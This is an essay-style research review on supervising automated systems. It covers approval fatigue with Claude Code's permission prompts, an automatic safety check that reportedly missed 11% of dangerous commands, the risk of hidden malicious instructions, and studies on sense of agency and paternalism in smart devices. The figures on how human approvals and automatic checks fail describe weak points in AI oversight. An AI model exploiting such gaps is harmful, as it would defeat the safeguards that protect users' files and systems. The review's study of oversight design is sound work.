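The act-or-ask rule assumes that a user who receives a question will think about it. Experience with AI agents that write software has cast doubt on this assumption. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. By default, it originally asked for approval before each of these actions, because a wrong command can delete files or damage a database.

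Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result of frequent approval requests as "approval fatigue". Most requests are for ordinary steps in a task the user has already ordered, so she keeps clicking "approve" and gradually stops reading. Some users avoid the requests by running the agent in a sealed-off environment, which takes effort to set up, and others turn off all requests in the settings. Like the truck drivers who switched off automatic braking because it annoyed them, those who turn the requests off have less protection than they would with a system that asked fewer questions.

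Fatigue gets worse as agents do more. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's website, argues that a person who checks every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or several run in parallel.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent and each received, at some point, a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. An automatic check, which lets most actions through and blocks those that look harmful, stopped 937 (89%) of the same commands.

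The testers may have been less careful than people working on their own files. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. A check that blocked every command would score 100%, so the check's usefulness depends on how rarely it blocks harmless commands. Still, people working on their own files would have to be several times more careful than the testers to match the check.

Inattention on this scale can make questions worthless. In the heating example with B = 1, L = 4 and c = 0.2, asking was the best option over most of the range when the resident was careful. Suppose instead that she approves every action she wants but rejects only some of those she doesn't want. She then has to catch more than 25% of the unwanted actions for asking to be the best option at any value of p. If she catches only 13.6%, the system should never ask, because she would have to answer the questions and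 would still suffer most of the mistakes.

### How programmers supervise their agents

Usage data show what programmers do when they can choose. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of them. Among people with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more. They stopped the agent in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.)

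Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each step beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, much as Schmidt and Herrmann proposed for automated processes generally. Part of the increase may occur simply because users who approve every step can stop the agent by refusing one, so they have less need to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months may also have been unusually trusting from the start.

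Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), not to guard against danger. In 17% of interruptions, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of these stops and sought approval for an action in only 11%. A choice between approaches is harder to answer with a routine click than a request for approval.

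These data come from one company's products, and Claude classified the reasons. Programming may also suit this way of working unusually well, because programmers can undo many mistakes. Across a wider sample of software that uses Claude, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. These conditions are close to those for which Maes recommended agents in 1997, where mistakes do little harm.

In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans. In a blog post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that the check was better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that it had still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He was especially worried about malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. Going back to manual approval would hardly have helped with the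 commands in Anthropic's test, since the testers stopped only 6 of the 116 that the automatic check let through. Willison prefers to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do serious harm.

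## Does the power to intervene make people feel in control?

A programmer who clicks "approve" a hundred times a day may miss most of her agent's dangerous commands and still feel in charge. Advocates of interruption think that automation makes people feel less in control, and that the power to intervene restores the feeling. Researchers have tested the first claim much more often than the second.

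### Ratings and intentional binding

The simplest way to find out whether people feel in control is to ask them. After a task, participants might rate how strongly they felt that they caused the result. But they may report what they know about the task instead of what they felt. Someone who has just watched a computer do everything is unlikely to say that she caused the result, whatever she felt.

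Psychologists therefore also use an indirect measure, intentional binding. When people deliberately press a key and hear a tone soon afterwards, the gap seems shorter to them than when something else moves their finger in the same way. Suppose a lamp comes on half a second after someone presses the switch. A resident might estimate the delay at 400 milliseconds if she pressed the switch herself, and at 500 if a machine pushed her finger down. Researchers treat the 100-millisecond difference as a sign of her sense of agency, without having to ask her who was responsible.

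### Handing over decisions step by step

*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) used both measures in a simulated flight task. Thirteen people from the French aerospace lab ONERA, with no expertise in controlling aircraft, watched a plane follow its route. When another aircraft got in the way, changing the plane's heading took three steps: choosing the new heading, entering it with a scroll wheel, and pressing a button to carry it out. A message then reported whether the plane had avoided the conflict, and participants estimated how long after the button press it had appeared.

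In one block of trials, participants did all three steps themselves. In the other blocks, the computer chose the heading, chose and entered it, or did everything while they watched. With each step the computer took over, the delay seemed longer and participants felt less strongly that they had caused the manoeuvre. The two measures were strongly correlated within individuals (−0.84 on average), although each correlation was based on only four data points.

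In three of the four blocks, participants' last step was to press the same button, which started the manoeuvre. Yet they felt less agency when the computer had chosen the heading, and less still when it had also entered it. At that stage, pressing the button was much like approving a finished proposal, and participants felt less responsible for the manoeuvre than when they had worked out the heading themselves.

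The fully automatic block is harder to compare with the others because participants pressed nothing and estimated the delay from a green light instead. Automation clearly affected participants' estimates when the real delay was 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, but not when it was 750 milliseconds.

Too much help can weaken the sense of agency. *I did that!* (Coyle, Moore and colleagues, 2012) varied how much assistance people received from a computer. According to the summary in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026), a little assistance was compatible with a sense of agency, but a lot reduced it even when it helped people reach their goals. Limerick and colleagues consider the balance between assistance and agency especially important in semi-automated systems whose human supervisor has to answer for failures.

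### When help makes people feel more in control

Automation doesn't always weaken people's sense of control. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, asked people to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar with a joystick. Participants weren't told that the computer was reducing their errors by a fixed percentage. If a participant was 30 pixels off, the cursor appeared about 20 pixels off at 33% automation and 3 pixels off at 90%. At 100%, the cursor followed the bar perfectly whatever the participant did with the joystick.

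Participants felt more in control with 33% automation than with none, and their sense of control began to decline only above 90%. At full automation, they felt less in control than with no automation, even though they rated their own performance higher than at any other level.

Participants may have taken credit for help they didn't know about, but this can't be the whole explanation. Ueda and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people steered a dot into a square with two keys. They felt more in control when a computer stopped the dot from moving away from the square, even if the researchers had told them about the help.

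In the joystick task, participants who got partial help kept moving the joystick, their movements still had some effect, and the cursor went roughly where they wanted. In the flight task, the computer took over whole decisions. A heating system is more like the flight task, since a resident doesn't steer the temperature all day and may only find out later that it has changed. The 90% figure is also the share of each error that the computer corrected, so it doesn't mean that a system could make 90% of a household's decisions without anyone feeling a loss of control.

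### A stop key that always works

If the power to stop a system were enough to make people feel in control, it shouldn't matter much who starts it. *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) reports an experiment that bears on this, though it mainly studies how automation affects people's willingness to take risks. Forty-three students watched a computer inflate balloons on a screen at ten pumps a second. They earned a little money for each pump but lost a balloon's earnings if it burst. They could press the space bar at any time to stop the inflation and keep the money. The experiment varied only how the inflation started.

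| How the inflation started | Felt control (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| The student pressed any key, whenever she liked | 5.12 |
| The student pressed a key that the computer specified, whenever she liked | 4.58 |
| The student had two seconds to press a key that the computer specified, or the inflation started anyway | 4.10 |
| The computer started the inflation by itself | 3.77 |

The students' sense of control fell by 1.36 points from the top of the table to the bottom, although they always made the decision that determined their earnings. They felt less in control when the computer chose between the A and L keys for them, even though the choice of key made no difference to the balloon.

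The stop key may still have made the students feel more in control. Every version had one, so the experiment can't show whether the ratings would have been lower without it. The ratings may also partly reflect the instructions. Before each balloon, a text explained how the inflation would start, and afterwards the students rated how much control over it they had felt. Over 120 balloons, some may have noticed what the researchers were comparing.

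A further experiment by Chen and Zhang suggests that information can make a stop key more valuable. A warning sometimes flashed when a balloon had reached 45% to 55% of its capacity. If it appeared at pump 30, a student who had learned the pattern could tell that the balloon would burst between about pump 55 and pump 67. Without a warning, she had to guess when to press the key. Among 51 students, felt control averaged 3.91 when the warning had an 80% chance of appearing and 3.46 when it had a 20% chance.

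But in the 2023 study *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, operators felt more in control when the system was less reliable. Chen and Zhang attribute the difference to the kind of error. Their own unreliable system failed to give warnings, while the one in the 2023 study gave false alarms, which may have kept people more engaged because they had to work out which alarms were real.

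### Who tells the machine what to do

People can also lose control to whoever programs or operates a machine. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, tried to separate the effect of this loss from that of the machine's autonomy. They showed 21 people at an American university a video of a household robot, described four versions of it, and asked how much agency they would feel as its user. Participants answered six items on topics such as control, decision making and responsibility, each on a five-point scale.

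The statistical model predicted an agency rating of 3.4 for a robot that the user operates by remote control, 2.5 for one that learns from the user's demonstrations and then works alone, and 1.5 for a fully autonomous one programmed by its manufacturer. It predicted 1.4 for a robot operated remotely by a professional. This last robot isn't autonomous, because a person controls every movement, but participants expected to feel about as little agency over it as over the fully autonomous one.

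Yang and colleagues conclude that users can keep much of their sense of agency over an autonomous robot if they program it themselves. However, participants also read that they could take over the user-programmed robot with a controller if they didn't like its behaviour, while the description of the fully autonomous robot didn't mention this option. Some of the one-point difference may therefore come from the power to intervene, and the study can't show how much.

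The participants didn't always choose the robot that would give them the most agency. They generally preferred the two autonomous robots for watering plants and fetching the mail, but overwhelmingly wanted to operate the robot themselves when the task was preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medication. They were all under 35 and were imagining robots they had never used, so people who depend on such help every day might choose differently.

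Giving a command with an arrow key is much quicker than teaching a robot what to do. In the second of two online experiments, Didion and colleagues had 50 people play a game in which a ghost moved left or right to collect or lose points. In some rounds, players pressed an arrow key, the computer repeated the direction aloud, and the ghost moved that way. In the others, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random.

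Players mostly judged that they had caused the ghost to move when they had chosen the direction, and that they hadn't when they had only pressed the space bar, whether they won or lost points. On the binding measure, however, the delay between the key press and the computer's voice seemed short to players whichever key they had pressed, but the delay between the voice and the ghost's movement did not. Didion and colleagues conclude that people instinctively feel agency over a computer's response to their instruction but not over the final outcome, even if on reflection they consider themselves its cause.

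The evidence that players lacked an instinctive feeling of control over the outcome is indirect. The second delay ran from the computer's voice to the movement, so players never judged the time between their key press and the movement. The researchers also adjusted each estimate for the error they would expect at that length of delay. These adjusted errors average about zero across all the estimates, so if one delay seems short, the other will tend to seem long. The comparison shows that the computer's response felt closer to the players' action than the movement did to the response, but not that players felt no control over the outcome.

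Didion and colleagues advise designers to make people pause and reflect so that they take responsibility for what a computer does on their behalf. The ratings suggest that letting people give specific instructions could also work. A resident who asks for 21 degrees by six o'clock may well regard the warm room as her own doing, even though software and a boiler did the work. If she only tells the system to make her comfortable, she is more like the player with the space bar and may be less likely to feel that she warmed the room herself.

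### Two music apps

These experiments varied how much a machine did or who directed it, but none took an autonomous system and added a way to intervene. Schweitzer and Van den Hende (2016) came closer in *To Be or Not to Be in Thrall to the March of Smart Products*. They measured perceived disempowerment, the feeling that a product takes away one's freedom to choose or act.

To find out whether people worry about disempowerment unprompted, the researchers gave 134 people a description of a health monitor that tests blood, suggests groceries and sends data to a doctor. Participants had five minutes to list its advantages and disadvantages. Of the 197 disadvantages they listed, 73 were about disempowerment. Most of these concerned dependence on the device, and a few concerned giving up responsibility. One person feared "stultification because you no longer think for yourself".

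In Study 2, 54 students each read about one of two music apps. With one, a user who hears a song she likes draws a clef in the air, and the app identifies the song and lets her buy it. The other downloads five new songs a month by itself, based on what she listens to. Students rated four statements about disempowerment from 1 to 7, including "This app makes decisions that I would prefer to make myself". The average rating was 4.24 for the autonomous app and 2.18 for the other. Students also wanted the autonomous app less, with an average of 2.97 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.88 for the other app.

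In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through a third factor, disempowerment accounted for the whole difference in interest. (The printed figures contain an error, since the estimate for this path, −1.11, lies outside its confidence interval of −1.08 to −0.39.) But the apps also do different jobs. One identifies a song playing in a pub and the other provides monthly downloads, so a student might want only one of these services, regardless of who makes the decisions. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that an app's autonomy can make people feel disempowered than that this feeling makes them less interested.

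### A heating system that asks first

Study 3 used two designs of one product, a heating program that learns a household's habits. A market research agency recruited 274 people, with an average age of 44, to read about it. In one version, the program acts on what it has learned. For example, it turns the heating down to 17 degrees at eight on workdays and back up to 21 when the resident is 20 minutes from home. In the other version, it announces these changes in advance, and the resident can press "OK" or "decline".

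People who read about the version with the buttons scored 0.93 points lower on disempowerment. They were also more interested in having the program, at 4.04 compared with 3.15. According to the mediation analysis, about half of this gain came from lower disempowerment, since each point less disempowerment went with about half a point more interest:

- Through disempowerment: −0.93 × −0.51 ≈ 0.47
- By other routes: 0.42
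- Total: 0.89

The researchers assigned the two versions at random, so the description caused the differences in disempowerment and in interest. How the effect divides between the two routes is less certain, because participants rated disempowerment and interest in one sitting, and those who liked the program may have judged it less disempowering for that reason.

The buttons mattered mainly to people who weren't keen on new technology. Participants rated their own innovativeness from 1 to 7 with statements such as "I like to experiment with new information technologies". The model gives the effect of the buttons as:

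change in disempowerment = −2.53 + 0.42 × innovativeness

The buttons lower disempowerment by 1.69 points for someone who scores 2 on innovativeness, by 0.43 for someone who scores 5, and by practically zero for someone who scores 6. Among highly innovative people, the researchers found no significant effect of the buttons on interest through disempowerment.

Schweitzer and Van den Hende attribute this to trust, arguing that innovative people expect technology to work and may find the extra step a burden. However, they didn't measure trust. A simpler explanation may be that the buttons had less to improve, because innovative participants already found the version without buttons much less disempowering than other participants did.

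### What the two buttons changed

The second version both told people what the program was going to do and let them refuse. This is the main difficulty in judging whether the power to intervene restores felt control. A full test would need four versions, to cover every combination of the two features.

| | Program doesn't announce its plan | Program announces its plan |
|---|---|---|
| Resident can't refuse or stop it | **Tested:** it lowers the heating without comment | Not tested: "Planning to lower the heating at 8 a.m." |
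| Resident can refuse or stop it | Not tested: a pause button | **Tested:** the same message with "OK" and "decline" |

The study does not separate the effect of the message from that of the buttons. Either a message alone or a pause button alone might have lowered disempowerment by 0.9 points, in which case the other would have added little or nothing.

One of the study's checks gives reason to doubt that the power to intervene explains all of the fall in disempowerment. Participants rated how easily they could step in if the product didn't act as they wanted. The average was 4.69 with the buttons and 4.21 without, a difference of about half a point. Disempowerment fell by nearly twice as much. Part of that fall may have come from knowing the plan, or from the courtesy of being asked. People without the buttons also gave ratings above the middle of the scale, perhaps because they assumed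 that any heating program could be switched off.

The program also asks before it automates something, and the description doesn't mention a way to stop it once it is running. This is opt-in activation rather than interruptibility. Suppose the resident pressed "OK" in October, and in January she is ill in bed when the heating goes down. A temporary override like the one Schmidt and Herrmann proposed would help her more than her earlier approval, but Study 3 didn't test one.

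Nobody in the study used the program either. Participants read about one polite request, so they didn't experience dozens of them or find out whether "decline" works. The description may therefore make asking look better than it would be in a real home, where a program with many habits to learn would ask many questions. It could also make the buttons seem less useful than they are, since people might come to value them only after the program had made a mistake.

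### Buttons in a driverless car

In a small virtual-reality experiment for the master's thesis *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?* (Delft University of Technology, 2025), Avgousti gave 36 people three simulated rides in a driverless car. They had no controls on the first ride. On the second, they could intervene while the car was driving by pressing one of two buttons. One made the car more cautious. The other overrode it, so that a moving car would stop and a stopping car would drive on. After seven seconds, the car went back to its normal behaviour. On the third ride, the car also explained what it was doing and why.

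The 17 participants who spoke positively about the buttons gave the car an average trust score of 5.03 out of 7. The other 19, whose views were mixed, neutral or negative, gave it 4.35. Avgousti treats this as evidence that control buttons increase trust, but it is only a correlation between liking the buttons and trusting the car. Participants rated their trust only after the third ride, when everyone had the buttons, so there is no score for a ride without them. People who said beforehand that they were comfortable with automation also trusted the car more, and some of them may have liked everything about it, including the buttons.

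The participants also compared the rides directly by ranking them from least to most uncomfortable. Twenty-four of the 36 found the ride with only buttons less uncomfortable than the ride with no controls, and 12 found it more uncomfortable. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. Thirty-two people ranked the third ride, with buttons and explanations, above each of the others. But everyone took the rides in the same order, so by the third ride they were also more used to the car and to virtual reality.

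The second ride may have been a poor test of the buttons. Avgousti told participants to press them as often as possible to learn what they did, and pressing them too often could cause a minor collision. Some people remained confused about the buttons' functions or doubted that they had any effect. Others valued the buttons even though they didn't need them much. One, who had rarely pressed them, said that being able to step in "gave me peace of mind". Advocates of interruption predict this feeling, but the thesis can't show how common it was because Avgousti didn't measure felt control separately.

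### Confirming a chatbot's action

Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing automation and control*, ran a larger test with a working system. Employed adults in Germany asked a chatbot to file a request for a business trip from Hamburg to Munich. One version filed the request as soon as it had enough details. The other first showed the details and waited for the user to confirm them. The abstract reports 451 participants, while the analysis covers 462.

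Afterwards, participants rated their own autonomy, their trust in the chatbot, and its transparency, ease of use and usefulness. The autonomy ratings used statements such as "I could control how the tasks were done". Taken together, the five ratings differed slightly between the versions, but the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). None of the ratings differed significantly by itself. The version and the participants' age and gender together accounted for only 3.5% of the variation in the ratings.

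In the heating study, the buttons lowered disempowerment by roughly 0.65 standard deviations. Hennekeuser and colleagues had about 230 people using each version of the chatbot, so they would very probably have detected an effect of that size on autonomy if there had been one. Either confirming an action does less for people than reading about a chance to refuse one, or the two situations differ in some way that matters.

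The chatbot study differs from the heating study in several ways. Its participants played a fictional employee, and a wrong booking would have had no consequences for them. Most of the autonomy statements were about freedom in how to do the task, which a final "yes" hardly changes. Most importantly, users of both chatbot versions had asked for the trip and supplied the details. Even without confirmation, the chatbot was following instructions they had just given, whereas the heating program without buttons inferred what the resident would want.

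This difference fits the pattern in the other experiments. People felt more in control when they had decided what the machine would do, by choosing the plane's heading or the ghost's direction. In the robot survey, people also expected more agency over a robot they had taught. In the flight task, people who only pressed the last button felt less control than those who had chosen the heading, and in the balloon game, felt control fell even when people had a stop key. The heating study also fits this pattern, even though residents used "OK" and "decline" buttons, because they were deciding on a rule that the program would follow every workday. That is closer to giving an instruction than to approving a single action.

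If so, a heating system might make residents feel more in control by asking them once which days they spend at home than by asking every morning whether it may turn the heating down. A resident who is ill in bed would still need a way to stop the system from turning the heating down.

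## Does informing users make automation feel less paternalistic?

In Schweitzer and Van den Hende's heating study, people found a program less disempowering when it announced its plans and let them decline. Advocates of keeping users informed would expect the announcement to help even without the option to decline, because they think the same machine should feel less paternalistic when it tells people what it is doing and why.

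### What a fair test would need

To test this claim, researchers would keep a system's actions and users' power to stop them the same, vary only the information, and measure perceived paternalism. They could install heating with a 19-degree limit in several hundred bedrooms and give every resident the same button to lift the limit. A quarter of the residents would get no messages. The rest would be told that the heating had just stopped at 19 degrees, that cool rooms are good for sleep, or both. After a month, all residents would fill in a questionnaire such as Rochi's.

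A resident who hears about a change in advance may feel less patronised because she has more actual control, rather than because she was informed. Sending the messages only when the action begins would reduce this problem.

No published experiment seems to meet all of these conditions. Rochi's studies examined how autonomous and human-like products are, not the information they give users. Other researchers either varied the information but measured autonomy, acceptance or reactance, or measured paternalism but varied something else. Their results are indirect evidence, and they are mixed.

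### Reasons for a temperature and reasons for a route

The experiment that comes closest to testing this is *Don't touch that dial* (Heatherly, Baker and Canfield, 2023), in which people set up an imaginary smart thermostat online and then read notifications that it had changed the temperature. People showed more reactance (the motivation to win back a threatened freedom) when the experiment used authoritative wording, set the temperature outside their preferences, or gave no reason for the change. When the new temperature was one they didn't want, giving a reason reduced their reactance and made them more willing to accept the change.

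This result supports explaining automated changes to users, because only the notifications differed. But everyone read a notification, so the experiment can't show whether announcing a change is better than making it silently. Reactance is also broader than perceived paternalism. Heatherly and colleagues see a use for their findings in "demand response", in which households use less energy when the grid is under strain. People may resent that too, although it isn't paternalistic.

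Sankaran, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Peoples' Perception of Autonomy and Reactance in Everyday AI Interactions*, got the opposite result for a thermostat. They showed 328 people, most of them under 25, videos of someone using eight invented apps. For half of the participants, the apps displayed reasons for their choices or suggestions. Asked whether the apps had given clear explanations, these participants averaged 3.67 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.79 for those who saw no reasons.

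Across all eight apps, explanations raised perceived autonomy by about 0.08 points and reactance by 0.02, and neither difference was significant. Sankaran and colleagues had planned the study assuming that explanations would raise autonomy by roughly 0.6 points. Given the margin of error, an average gain in autonomy of more than 0.2 points is unlikely.

The average combines very different results for different apps, though. The table shows how much each app's ratings changed when it gave reasons. Effects in bold met the stricter standard the researchers set because they were testing eight apps.

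| App | Change in autonomy | Change in reactance |
|---|---|---|
| Car navigation | **+0.52** | **−0.36** |
| Film recommendations | +0.24 | +0.02 |
| Online shopping | +0.16 | +0.06 |
| Email correction | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| Hotel booking | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Social media | −0.06 | +0.14 |
| Fitness coach | −0.14 | +0.12 |
| Thermostat | −0.20 | **+0.26** |

Navigation accounts for most of the overall gain in autonomy. The average gain across the other seven apps is only 0.02 points. For the thermostat, giving reasons raised reactance from about 2.6 to 2.8, which is still below the middle of the scale.

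Sankaran and colleagues suggest that reasons matter more when people feel the consequences at once and have to act on a recommendation. This fits navigation, but they also say that people notice the effects of the thermostat almost immediately, and that is where giving reasons did the most harm.

A better explanation may be that drivers can act on the reasons. Someone who learns that a street is closed can judge whether the detour makes sense and choose another route if it doesn't. The thermostat in the video had already set the temperature, so its reasons only justified the choice. One participant who had seen the reasons said that the thermostat considered many factors but "didn't however let the user apply their personal preferences".

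This still doesn't explain why reasons helped in the experiment by Heatherly and colleagues. Their participants had their own preferences, and reasons were useful when the thermostat went against those preferences. The people watching the videos had no stake in how warm a stranger's home was, so they may have had little need for an explanation.

*What Are You Hiding?* (2018) offers some support for this idea. It used the "E-meter", a program that estimates from a written account of an experience whether the writer's emotions were positive or negative. Showing users how the program worked made it seem less accurate when its output matched their expectations, but when the output contradicted them, the same information limited the drop in perceived accuracy. The study did not measure paternalism, but the pattern would fit both thermostats and the navigation system, since a change of route is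 often a surprise.

The wording of the questionnaire may have contributed too. One of the five statements about reactance in the video study was that the system might irritate the user by pointing out the obvious. A reason that everyone could have guessed would raise the score on that statement. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference for the thermostat, because agreement with that statement alone would have to rise by 1.3 points to produce it. Participants were also guessing how "the user" would feel, and they may feel differently at home.

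### Announcing an action

Advocates of information also want systems to tell people what will happen next. Le Goff, Rey and colleagues (2018), in *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, tested this in two experiments in which people supervised automated aircraft. Messages about what the system was about to do made people accept it more readily and improved their performance. According to a review by Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, messages that display a system's intentions in this kind of task also strengthen the supervisor's sense of control. (Berberian worked on both papers.)

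Pagliari and colleagues propose that explanations strengthen people's sense of agency, and that this makes them accept a system. One reason to think so is that people feel more in control of an effect they expected than of one they didn't. An announcement lets people expect an effect even if they had no part in the decision.

Another experiment gives less clear evidence about agency. In *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* (2022), participants had to avoid obstacles with a system that could show how confident it was in its decision. They viewed the system more favourably when it was "explicable" in this way. But the system's assistance also had benefits, including a stronger sense of agency, so we can't conclude from their favourable view that the display made them feel like the cause of what happened.

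Perceived paternalism is not quite the opposite of acceptance or of a sense of control. A parent who gives a child ten minutes' warning before bedtime may avoid an argument, but still decides when the child goes to bed. People who supervise aircraft have little reason to think the automation is meant to improve their lives.

Hock, Babel and colleagues (2019) did ask about paternalism in *Towards Opt-Out Permission Policies to Maximize the Use of Automated Driving*, but they tested only 19 students in a driving simulator. A voice told all of them when the car could drive itself, and an icon showed a reason to let it, such as a traffic jam or a speed camera. For six drivers, the automation switched on after ten seconds unless they refused. For seven, the automation was still off when a ten-second countdown ended. The other six just had a button for turning it on.

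The drivers rated the car's paternalism on a scale up to 7, averaging 2.7 when the automation switched itself on, 1.5 when it stayed off after the countdown, and 1.8 when they had only the button. Hock and colleagues conclude that drivers found the opt-out version more patronising, but the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). With only six people in a group, one driver answering 7 instead of 1 raises the average by one point.

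Since every driver got an announcement and a reason, the study can't show what effect the information had. It does suggest that information and a veto may not be enough to make opt-out feel as respectful as opt-in. One driver was frustrated because the car seemed to imply that she couldn't handle the situation herself. An icon for "complicated road situation", one of the four reasons the car gave, could easily strengthen that impression.

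But half of the drivers in the opt-out group liked the idea, and one was glad not to have to decide. They also rarely let the car take over by itself. In 87% of cases they didn't wait for the countdown to finish, and they usually pressed the button to turn the automation on. Comfort ratings were practically the same in all three groups, so a driver could find the car somewhat patronising and still be comfortable with it.

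The announcement also helped to confuse one driver, who was approaching a traffic jam at about 100 kilometres an hour. The driver heard that the automation would switch on in ten seconds, thought it was already on, and had to brake hard to avoid a collision. Hock and colleagues consider such mode confusion the main danger of opt-out activation.

People seem to dislike defaults in other settings too, at least when they think about them. In three studies, *And How Would That Make You Feel?* described various attempts to influence a choice and asked people how autonomous they would feel. They expected to feel less autonomous with a preset default than with open persuasion, information about what most people do, or no attempt to influence them. The researchers had explained the default to all of them, so telling people about a default doesn't necessarily make it feel like an ordinary recommendation.

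### Explaining an override

In *Explaining Authoritative Control Interventions in Automated Driving*, Dixon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) studied what to tell drivers who can't refuse, unlike those in the opt-out study. Their 46 participants drove in a simulator in which the car either blocked their control or took it away, as a future car might do in immediate danger. Afterwards, a text message explained what had happened. Some versions gave the reason for the intervention, and others described how control was now divided between the driver and the car.

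Drivers understood the intervention better, trusted the car more and relied on it more appropriately when a message explained why the car had intervened. But the messages only slightly affected drivers' opinion of the intervention, which depended mainly on the driving situation.

This is probably the most useful evidence on actions that people can't overrule. It suggests that explaining an override can clear up confusion without much effect on whether people approve of it. Most drivers would presumably be grateful if the car took over the steering to avoid a pedestrian, even without a message. An honest explanation may make them angrier if the car took over because of a plastic bag.

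The experiment didn't measure perceived paternalism, and an emergency override may not be paternalistic, because the car might be protecting the driver, a pedestrian or both. To test the claim about paternalism, researchers could keep the manoeuvre the same and vary whether drivers are told it protects them, a pedestrian or both.

### When reasons become pressure

Detailed reasons can also affect people who remain free to decide. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Margondai, Willox and colleagues (2026) gave 557 business students imaginary decisions about matters such as hiring, budgets and suppliers, each with a recommendation from an AI system. Half of the students got only a brief recommendation, and the other half also got six to eight supporting points. All the students then rated seven statements on a five-point scale, including "I would feel this decision is MY decision".

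Perceived autonomy averaged 3.73 with the detailed reasons and 3.84 without. A randomly chosen student who got the detailed reasons would score lower than one who didn't about 55% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected if the reasons made no difference. The effect went in the same direction in all six scenarios but was significant in only two when each was tested separately, though Margondai and colleagues call it robust. At the end of the session, the two groups rated autonomy in working with AI almost identically, at 3.38 and 3.37.

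The effect is too small and short-lived to show that explanations do much harm, but it weakens the claim that more information always makes people feel freer. The students could accept or reject every recommendation, so nothing forced them to give up control.

Margondai and colleagues suggest three explanations but tested none of them. The students may have found it hard to move away from a well-argued recommendation, they may have felt that the AI had already done the thinking, or the long list may have made the decision seem too difficult. The second explanation fits the flight experiment by Berberian and colleagues, in which people felt less agency when they only carried out a heading that the computer had chosen.

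It also matters that the reasons all supported one option. Eight arguments for hiring one candidate read as advocacy, and a student who prefers another has to answer them. A comparison of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses would have given her as much information and left more of the judgement to her. The experiment doesn't show whether students would have felt more autonomous with such a comparison.

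*Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) found that people experienced help from AI as a greater threat to their self-image than help from a human colleague, even when they had asked for the help. If they feel threatened because the helper is a machine, explaining the help won't remove that feeling, and might even add to it by making the machine look more capable than the person.

### Information that reveals paternalism

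People who haven't noticed a restriction, like the user whose assistant secretly declined a dinner invitation, have no reason to feel patronised. *Technology Paternalism and the Reactance Deficit* reports an online study in which 137 people had to buy a T-shirt while using a budget app. Depending on the group, the app did nothing, nudged them, imposed a restriction they could reverse, imposed one they couldn't, or restricted them covertly. Participants gave their reactions immediately afterwards, and again after reading about AI-supported decisions and how these can be paternalistic.

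The study concludes that people may have a "reactance deficit", a difficulty in resisting even highly paternalistic AI. This deficit is easiest to understand when the restriction is covert. If the app hides every T-shirt that costs more than 20 euros, the shopper sees a shop with cheap T-shirts. Telling her about the filter should make the app feel more paternalistic, and she would be right to feel that way.

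Lower perceived paternalism can't be the only test of whether information improves a design, because a secret filter would then count as better than a disclosed one. When users haven't noticed a restriction, a rise in perceived paternalism after they learn of it may be a sign that the information has worked.

However, the information in this study wasn't neutral. People who have just read about paternalistic AI may look for it in the app they used, or guess what the researchers want to hear. The group whose app did nothing is a useful check, because any change in their reactions would have to come from the text or from answering twice. The study had 137 people in five groups, or only about 27 per group, so it could miss moderate differences between types of restriction.

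Explanations can also draw people's attention to a problem. In *Ignorance is Bliss?*, Seymour and Such (2023) described voice assistants to 1,314 people who already used one, and varied whether the description dealt with trust, privacy or security. Explanations about privacy reduced privacy concerns, but explanations about trust made people more concerned about trust. A message that a heating system "always acts in your interest" might similarly make a resident wonder why she needed to be told.

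Giving a user the reason for an automated action may reveal that somebody is trying to change her behaviour. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) cites older research in which people who had been alerted to a message's persuasive intent were harder to persuade and less willing to engage with it. A resident who is told that "cool rooms are good for sleep", for example, learns that someone wants to influence how she sleeps, when she might otherwise have thought that her radiator was faulty.

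But openness about influence doesn't always provoke resistance. *Transparent by choice* (Paunov, Vogel and colleagues, 2022) found that people were more likely to go along with a digital default when its designers disclosed it voluntarily. Perhaps people reward honesty, or take the disclosure as a sign that the default is a good choice. Either way, going along with a default doesn't show that they felt free.

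### Why the results differ

The difference between information users can act on and justification helps explain several results. Giving reasons worked best in navigation, where people could act on them, and less well when the reasons justified a temperature or a recommendation. But the thermostat experiment by Heatherly and colleagues is an exception, unless its participants felt they could do something with the reasons. Nobody seems to have compared a reason users can act on with an equally long one they can't, in the same system.

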